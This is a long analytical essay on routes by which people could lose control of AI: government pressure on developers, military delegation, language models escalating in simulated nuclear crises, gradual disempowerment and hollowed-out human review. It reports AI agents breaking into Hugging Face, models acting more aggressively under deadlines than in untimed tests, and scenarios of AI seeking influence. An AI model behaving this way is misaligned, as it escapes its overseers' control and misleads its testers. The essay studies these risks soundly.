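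The government lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. An executive order that month also set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part. That threat may make the arrangement more effective than a voluntary promise alone, but enforcing it is at officials' discretion.

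The order was meant to stop foreigners from misusing the models. American staff could lawfully have kept running them inside the company, so a similar order wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's tests a month later. Some people suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had cancelled a $200 million contract after Anthropic refused to let it use the models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, which suggests officials were worried about hacking more generally.

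So the United States can take a product off the market within hours, at least when the company obeys. The government acted within days of the two models' release, before many businesses could have come to depend on them. Even later, customers may be able to replace one supplier fairly easily. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models in about three months. But it was moving to other AI suppliers, and Collingridge's argument suggests that giving up AI altogether would have been much harder.

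### The case against acting early

Governments can also regulate too early. A rule based on a wrong guess may miss the danger and still impose burdens. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods let companies build dangerous models with fewer operations, the law will not cover them. The June order may have been a different kind of mistake. Dozens of security executives objected to it, and one told Roytburg that it hurt defenders as well as attackers, because companies use the same models to find flaws in their own code.

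Rules can also protect large companies from competition. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state laws are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is plausible for laws that cover thousands of companies, but less persuasive for laws on frontier AI, which mostly don't apply to small companies. Utah's bill, for instance, applied its heaviest duties only to developers earning at least $500 million a year.

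Delaying AI adoption can also harm the public. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what frontier safety rules would cost. But the general concern is serious, because people who would have benefited from a technology that never arrived don't know who they are and can't lobby for it. Olson's argument therefore applies to some victims of excessive regulation too.

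As the race models showed, liability works much better for small accidents than for loss of control. This weakens the argument by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that liability already gives companies a strong incentive to prevent harm.

These objections apply most strongly to rules that ban or require particular technical methods before anyone knows which ones work, and much less to duties to report incidents and give inspectors access to internal tests. Such duties cost comparatively little, and governments would learn more about the danger while the technology is still easy to change. But inspectors need enough expertise to understand what they see, and their superiors have to be willing to act on it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA itself estimated that many more people could die, but it did not ground the aircraft until after a second crash.

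## How could rivalry between states weaken human control?

Even a government with skilled inspectors may not want to slow its AI developers, for fear that a foreign rival would get ahead. States can also frighten each other into taking risks even when neither plans to attack.

### The security dilemma

Two states can both end up less secure even though each only meant to protect itself. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. Suppose country A builds an AI system that finds weaknesses in its own computer networks. The same system could find weaknesses in country B's networks, so B can't tell whether A is preparing to defend itself or to attack. B builds a stronger system to be safe. A takes this as proof that B is hostile and responds in turn. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis showed how leaders'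 biases in reading each other's intentions can contribute to such spirals.

A government can fine companies and enforce their contracts, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China, so an agreement between them lasts only as long as both want to keep it. States also hide their military capabilities, and the race models suggest that rivals may never stop racing if they can't quickly see whether the other has stopped. Finally, a company that loses a race loses money, but a government may believe that defeat would end its country's independence. Leaders who believe this may accept a risk of disaster that they would otherwise reject.

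In one respect, states have more reason than companies to be careful. Most of the harm from a disaster can fall on people outside the company that caused it, but many of those people would be a government's own citizens.

### Pressure on developers to drop restrictions

Governments can weaken human control by pressing developers to work faster or to remove limits on what their models will do. The best-documented case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

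Anthropic was already letting the military use its model Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It refused only mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The disagreement became much more serious when the company raised concerns about how the military had used Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Defence officials then questioned whether they could rely on Claude during operations.

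Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's side in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). He wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". The department threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it kept its restrictions, or to force their removal under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

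The next day, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Trump accused the company of putting American lives at risk through its "selfishness", according to an interview transcript in The Singju Post. In his formal determination of 3 March, Hegseth called Claude a "significant supply chain risk" and said no milder measure was reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. His department gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

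Both sides claimed to be defending proper control. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. The department feared that a supplier could train a model to refuse work the department considered lawful and necessary. An unexpected refusal during an operation would also reduce the commander's control.

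In August, a federal judge in California set aside one of the department's two designations, because the law behind it covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The court held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulating the product, and that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

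OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Amodei says that even OpenAI later described that deal as confusing. Anthropic therefore lost a customer by refusing, but the military was not left short of AI. Other developers could see what can happen to a company that keeps restrictions the government dislikes.

The dispute is only partly about loss of control. The limit on surveillance would prevent people from abusing an AI system they do control. The limit on autonomous weapons matters more here, because it keeps a person in decisions to kill. The appeals court's reasoning could also affect one safeguard against a rogue leader, training models to refuse illegal orders. If the motive for such training doesn't matter, the department could exclude a model because it might mistake a lawful order for an illegal one. But the ruling only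 lets the department stop using Claude and keep it out of contractors' work for the department, and doesn't force Anthropic to change the model.

There is less evidence that governments have made developers work faster. Trump has said the priority in AI is to beat China, and Amodei opened his February statement by stressing the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries. But American developers were already racing one another, so it's hard to tell how much the rivalry with China speeds them up.

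### Why armed forces hand decisions to machines

Armed forces may also delegate decisions to software to avoid losing to a faster opponent. Suppose a warship's crew needs 60 seconds to confirm that an approaching object is a hostile missile, and the missile takes 90 seconds to arrive. An officer has time to approve each shot. If the rival then builds a missile that arrives in 40 seconds, the navy has to let software fire without approval or accept that the ship may sink. Once the navy buys equally fast missiles, the rival faces the same choice, so both sides may hand the decision to software even if neither wants to.

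Swarms of drones could extend this problem from single shots to whole battles. A guest on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez expects the biggest change to be in command, because swarms could respond to an enemy faster and coordinate on a larger scale than people can.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that military superiority doesn't guarantee safety, because it may deter attacks but can't deter accidents. Rivals usually copy a new technology soon after its invention, and some spend less on safety. More complex systems then interact in ways nobody planned. Danzig concluded that the American national security establishment would lose control of its creations on a number of occasions. He meant accidents, unexpected behaviour and sabotage, most of which people could presumably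 recover from, so his prediction is broader than loss of control in the strict sense. He also thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk.

Danzig did not expect a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's action, to help much. He explained in Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) that by the time the decision reaches that person, it may be too late to change anything. He wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start and plan for recovery after a failure.

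### Petrov and Perimeter

A person in the loop can catch a false alarm from a warning system. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, had to decide whether to confirm the warning to his superiors. He judged it a malfunction (Miller, 2021). The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

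Miller's claim that the world came within a phone call of nuclear annihilation is probably too strong, because Petrov couldn't launch anything himself and Soviet leaders would still have had to believe the warning when ground radar showed no missiles. Even so, he removed one step towards a mistaken launch. He could do so because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and had a few minutes to think. An operator without such knowledge or time might have confirmed the warning.

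False alarms were also common on the American side. Between 1977 and 1985, the North American Aerospace Defense Command held more than 20,000 first-stage conferences on possible missile alerts, or about six a day, according to figures that Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite. Staff took 1,152 of them to a second stage. Suppose an automatic system had handled all 20,000 and wrongly launched only once in every 100,000 alerts. The chance of at least one mistaken launch would have been

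1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18% over those nine years. The error rate is invented, but it shows how reliable a machine must be when it makes the same irreversible decision thousands of times.

In 1985, the Soviet Union delegated part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine, when it put a system called Perimeter on duty. As David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the high command failed, a few officers in a deep bunker would receive the authority to launch. They could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

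Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, argued that it made a mistaken war less likely, because leaders who were sure that their country could retaliate even after their deaths had less reason to launch at the first alarm. Delegation can therefore give people more time for one decision while removing their control over another. But the officers in the bunker would have been in a much worse position than Petrov. They would have had little information beyond the machine's output, and their orders were to launch, so they would have stopped a mistaken attack only if they had been willing to disobey.

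### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London acknowledges that nobody proposes to let language models decide on nuclear war, but armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he therefore tested how such models reason in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

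The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one and the opponent received no notice that the change was unintended.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

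The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result for anyone who tests AI systems. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost to both of the other models. In games with one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of them. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 much more restrained than it was.

The 95% figure reflects the game's design as much as the models' behaviour. The side that escalated further gained territory, so restraint put a player at a disadvantage, and some scenarios included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. Each deadline also came with its own story, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He also warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. No people played the game for comparison,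 though Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Together, the two studies are a good reason not to trust a model's advice in a crisis without much more testing, but they can't show how often real leaders would follow that advice.

### Wars outside the great powers

The countries most tempted to rely on AI in a war may not be the ones that build it. Kempkey and colleagues argue that a long civil war can leave a state short of officials and officers, and that AI systems with wide access and little supervision might replace them. If a system misbehaved in a war zone, outsiders might not notice, realise that AI was the cause, or be able to reach the machines to shut them down. The last problem is especially important because loss of control depends on how hard control is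 to recover.

Kempkey and colleagues call this their most speculative argument and don't try to estimate the risk. It depends on weaker states or armed groups obtaining highly capable AI, perhaps from models that anyone can download. They also point out that war could make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because failures in battle do so much damage.

### Do states want weapons they can't control?

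The same objection applies to great powers. Armed forces depend on obedience, and a weapon that ignores orders can endanger its owner as well as the enemy. The Stanley Center reports that Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, said the American military would never pursue "true autonomy". Such promises are easy to make before a rival has a faster weapon. The coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s are better evidence that a state would accept some risk of delay to keep control. The Department of War also complained that Claude was too unreliable, rather than too obedient.

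Even a state that wants to keep control can lose it by mistake. Officers may believe they can override a system when they no longer have time to, and no government can test its weapons against every secret system a rival has built.

Rivals have also agreed to limit dangerous weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. Arms control seems to work best when each side can count what the other has agreed to limit. Inspectors can count large data centres, but they can't tell from outside what software the centres run, and anyone with access to a model can copy it in secret.

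Other critics doubt that the race is as real as governments claim. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety. CNAS (2019) similarly warned that the perception of a race would lead countries to rush out unsafe systems. People who want military contracts or lighter regulation have a motive to talk about a race with China. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was far too small for an arms race, though this is weak evidence about 2026.

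Even if these criticisms are right, the danger remains, because leaders who wrongly believe they are in a race will take the same risks as leaders who really are in one. But if their fear is based partly on exaggeration, better information about the other side could reduce it.

### Where the US–China talks stand

Danzig recommended that rivals agree on ways to report accidents to each other, and the United States and China have begun to discuss this. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, in which Washington promises the next exchange "by" November and Beijing promises it "in" November.

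The announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping human judgment in command (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet). Neither government appears to have announced any results yet.

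Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on when to warn each other. California has such a rule, but there is no US federal one. Governments also can't warn each other about incidents that companies haven't noticed. In July, OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

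## Could people hand over control step by step, without an accident?

Each route described so far involves a failure, such as staff dismissing a warning or a machine firing before anyone can stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its owner asked. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many voluntary steps of delegation to AI, without a single decisive event.

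### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also can't run without people's work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, although it's easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without them.

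In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Companies sell coffee because people who earn wages buy it. If AI did most of the work, households without another income would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those households want.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Revenue from AI companies could have the same effect, and AI could also replace many of the officials and police who might refuse an order.

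Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out. Kulveit and colleagues fear that harmful ideas could last longer once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read. An early example they give is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. Sydney did little harm, but it has persisted partly because other companies' models can now easily imitate it.

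People could hand over control gradually without anyone planning it. If one company's managers approve every deal and a rival's software closes deals in seconds, the first company loses business until it lets software close its deals too. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the handover harder to reverse.

Handing over control step by step could lead to relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than today but decide very little. It could also lead to absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

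### How one system can weaken the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which governments, markets and public opinion might correct one another can also do damage. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes for decades.

Repairing one system can make people more dependent on another. Suppose AI replaces most jobs in a country, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Households can buy food again, but they now depend on the government, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. If the AI companies then lobby for lower payments, most citizens can't threaten to strike because they have no jobs. They can still protest and vote, but AI systems choose much of the news they see. The government could regulate those systems, but that would give it more power over what citizens read.

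Each step in this chain is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong any of them is. The last step, from weak influence to permanent loss, has the least support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Some versions of the story would leave a small group in charge of obedient AI, which would be a seizure of power rather than loss of control in the sense used here.

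### Do the AI systems have to be misaligned?

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what the people it works for want. Two earlier accounts of a gradual decline depend more on misalignment than Kulveit and colleagues' account does.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go wrong. In one, developers train AI on what they can measure, such as positive feedback from users, and society slowly drifts towards good scores and away from what people care about. In the other, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which eventually causes a sudden breakdown. Christiano said in the comments that he was describing what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want, so both scenarios require misaligned systems.

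Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) emphasises competition more. In his main story, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Largely automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

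Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up. Both versions end the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates further. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one system or company may not be enough.

But the companies in Critch's story end up with misaligned objectives, and it isn't obvious that competition alone would lead to the same outcome. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as its rivals and still pay its profits to people. It might drain a river if the damage fell on others, but governments know how to regulate ordinary externalities like this, if they still have the power to do so.

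Kulveit and colleagues assume the least about the technology. In their account, the whole economy could drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions, so solving the technical problem of alignment would not be enough to prevent this. However, if every system obeys someone, those people could together order a halt. The drift becomes loss of control in the strict sense only when nobody can give that order or enforce it.

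### How approval becomes a formality

A company can keep requiring a person to approve everything an AI system does, even when the approval is no longer much of a check. One reason approvals weaken is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it properly. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong with 99 changes has little reason to look closely at the hundredth.

People may also lose the skills they need to check AI's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee because people lose these skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites recent randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code,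 and weren't much faster on average. The experiments show that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill, but they don't show that experts lose skills they already have.

Automation bias can also decrease. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine more often. But feeling accountable doesn't give people more time to check.

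Suppose a company has 10 reviewers, and each can properly check 20 changes to its software a day. Together they can check

10 × 20 = 200

changes. If the company produces 200 changes a day, they check all of them. If AI agents raise output to 2,000, they check a tenth.

Suppose that 1% of changes contain a serious fault and that reviewers catch 80% of the faults in the changes they check. At 200 changes a day, there are two faults, and on average 0.4 gets through. At 2,000 changes, there are 20 faults. The reviewers see two of them and catch 1.6 on average, so 18.4 get through. A tenfold rise in output has led to a 46-fold rise in missed faults. To check every change in an eight-hour day, the reviewers would have to cut the time they spend on each one from 24 minutes to 2.4.

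These figures are illustrative. A real company could have its reviewers check the riskiest changes and another AI model check the rest. That would help a great deal, unless the second model missed the same faults as the first, which is called a common-cause failure.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something like this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of software changes per engineer within a year. The researchers had records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

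The number of changes at the company more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

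The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards. Its staff may have stopped reviewing changes that had never needed much review, and someone who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. But He and colleagues caution that counting undone changes misses many defects and is a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain.

The study's main estimate is that AI increased output by about 46%, rather than doubling it, after allowing for company-wide changes in each month. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so others may see smaller effects. Still, review is often limited elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source software were closed without an explicit review.

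### Delegation at the frontier developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude did most of the work from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved it.

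These figures come from the developers, who sell coding tools and benefit from advertising high numbers. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. But some staff describe their work in similar terms. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

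None of this shows who holds authority. Ministers rarely draft the laws they propose, but that doesn't mean the drafters run the country. If AI wrote all of a developer's code, people could still decide which models to train, reject a result and check that their rejection had taken effect. But a company where AI wrote only a tenth of the code might have given up more control if that tenth included the monitoring software and nobody understood it.

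Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. An engineer who can't explain a piece of code may still control what the product does if the tests are good. Keeping that control becomes much harder if AI also writes the tests and summarises the results. Anthropic's definition of "leads" leaves approval with a person, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the person to understand the work.

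### Could owners and voters take the tasks back?

People delegate all the time without losing authority. Shareholders can dismiss a manager, and voters can replace a government. People could presumably also take back the tasks they had handed to AI systems if those systems began to serve them badly.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that using this right may be too damaging. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't, and the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least say. They also cite an argument that ownership doesn't protect people during rapid change, since English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But the landowners lost power to other people, so the example shows only that some owners can fall behind.

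The reply is stronger for companies than for voters. A company that takes a task back from AI when its competitors don't can lose customers within months, but a government can make every company in the country follow the same rule. People can also keep political influence without doing paid work, as pensioners do. Norway has earned huge sums from oil and remained a democracy, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil and still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue if people build them before it arrives.

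### Would aligned AI warn people?

Carl Shulman raised another objection in the discussion of Christiano's post. He argued that people who had fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and largely reverse the damage. He therefore expected either a recovery or a nearly total loss of control, with little in between.

Shulman was responding to Christiano, whose median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, Christiano thought, they would most likely still have prevented obvious harms, such as AI systems killing people, for a long time. Everything would look fine on video, but the deeper problem would involve facts too complicated for people to follow. Shulman's objection would still apply unless the AI systems were too poorly aligned to explain the problem in simpler terms.

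Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests, in reply to Shulman, that even a perfectly honest AI's warnings help only if people can act on them together. Suppose an AI adviser tells a chief executive that automation across the industry is eroding human influence. If she asks whether her company should stop automating, the adviser may truthfully answer that stopping alone would bankrupt the company without affecting the wider trend.

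AI might help with that too. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. So they accept that aligned AI could be part of the solution but doubt it would be enough without new institutions.

### Is AI different from earlier automation?

Machines have taken over weaving, washing and arithmetic, but people still run companies and governments. Workers moved to other tasks, and their share of US output hardly changed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines did narrow jobs and left people to decide how to use them. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, whereas AI may be able to work that out as well as do the sum.

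This argument depends on AI eventually replacing people in nearly every kind of work. If some essential work still needs people, because AI can't do it or because the law reserves it for them, those people keep some bargaining power.

Early wage trends can't settle the question. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be consistent with both their view and their critics'. The argument could still be right, but people should look for other evidence.

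### What would count as evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without human supervision, and how complex laws become. These measures would show how far delegation has gone, but not whether people could reverse it.

Attempts to take tasks back from AI would be more informative. If companies tried to restore human decisions after a failure and found that they no longer had the skilled staff, or lost customers to automated rivals, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. So would a large, lasting fall in workers' share of output, if governments then relied on AI revenue and listened less to voters. If companies regularly reclaimed tasks at a modest cost, or if rules requiring human decisions stayed in force despite strong competition, that would support their critics. The company that He and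 colleagues studied could run a small version of this test by once again requiring people to comment on more of the changes and measuring how much output it lost.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to find out whether human approval still means anything. Independent auditors would choose pieces of a developer's research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If staff couldn't adequately explain a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits would find at least one failure with a probability of

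1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99,

or about 99%. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes a frontier developer's work depend on passing such a test. If staff passed year after year while AI did more of the work, that would be good evidence against the claim that their oversight had become empty. It still wouldn't show that they could afford to say no.

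## Do accidents and near misses make institutions change course?

Companies and governments that ignore the danger of losing control of AI might still take it seriously after a smaller accident. People who write about AI risk call such an accident a warning shot. There is some basis for expecting this, since American nuclear plants reformed after Three Mile Island.

An accident leads to correction only if people notice it, explain it correctly and make changes that last. If each step had an 80% chance of following the one before, all three would happen about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The accident also has to happen while people can still change course.

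### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's mission had succeeded, that it had failed, or that it had escaped failure partly by chance. Participants rated the manager who escaped failure by chance about as well as the one who succeeded, and rated the manager who failed significantly lower.

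In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely.

This is usually a mistake. Suppose engineers believe that a part fails on either 1% or 10% of flights, with both rates equally likely, and that one such failure in ten destroys the vehicle. The risk of disaster on each flight is then

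0.1 × 5.5% = 0.55%.

Now the part fails and the vehicle survives. This is ten times as likely if the higher rate is the true one, so the engineers should be about 91% confident in the higher rate. The risk becomes

0.1 × (0.91 × 10% + 0.09 × 1%) ≈ 0.92%.

The near miss should therefore worry them more. It could reassure them if they had been very unsure how often a failure destroys the vehicle, but one survival is weak evidence of how often that happens.

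People's reactions to a near miss also depend on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

Real organisations show a similar pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied 64 airlines between 1990 and 2007. It found that airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near misses only when the signs of risk were obvious. Records of problems on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 suggest that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's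 tragedies*.

### Do organisations learn from real failures?

The best-known evidence that accidents make institutions change course comes from rocket launches. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, compared what launch organisations learned from failures and from successes. The study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that, a year later, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

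*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the statistical method behind this and several similar studies. Researchers use the method to predict whether each attempt will fail from the numbers of earlier successes and earlier failures. If a company's launches are grouped by how many failures came before them, every group except perhaps the last is a run of successes that ends in one failure. The failure always comes after the most successes in its group, so earlier successes appear to make failure more likely. The method balances this by making earlier failures appear to reduce the chance of failure, even if every result is random.

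The paper then checks for this problem in data on American liver transplants. With the standard method, hospitals seemed to learn from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in randomly generated data, where nobody could have learned anything. A better method looks at the outcomes of the next few operations. Across about 111,700 transplants, if a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, slightly more likely to die within a day too.

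Madsen and Desai's model differed in some details, so this doesn't refute their finding, but the 89% figure deserves much less confidence than its precision suggests. The transplant result doesn't rule out slower improvement, because a hospital that spent a year changing its procedures after a death wouldn't have improved by the next operation.

### *Columbia*: the same mistake 17 years later

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry.

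The shuttle's design requirements didn't allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on many flights. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to think of foam as a maintenance problem, much as they had accepted damage to the booster seals before *Challenger*. In October 2002, months before the *Columbia* accident, a large piece of foam came off during the launch of *Atlantis*, but NASA investigated only minimally. The magazine strategy+business contrasts this with the response to *Columbia*, when investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

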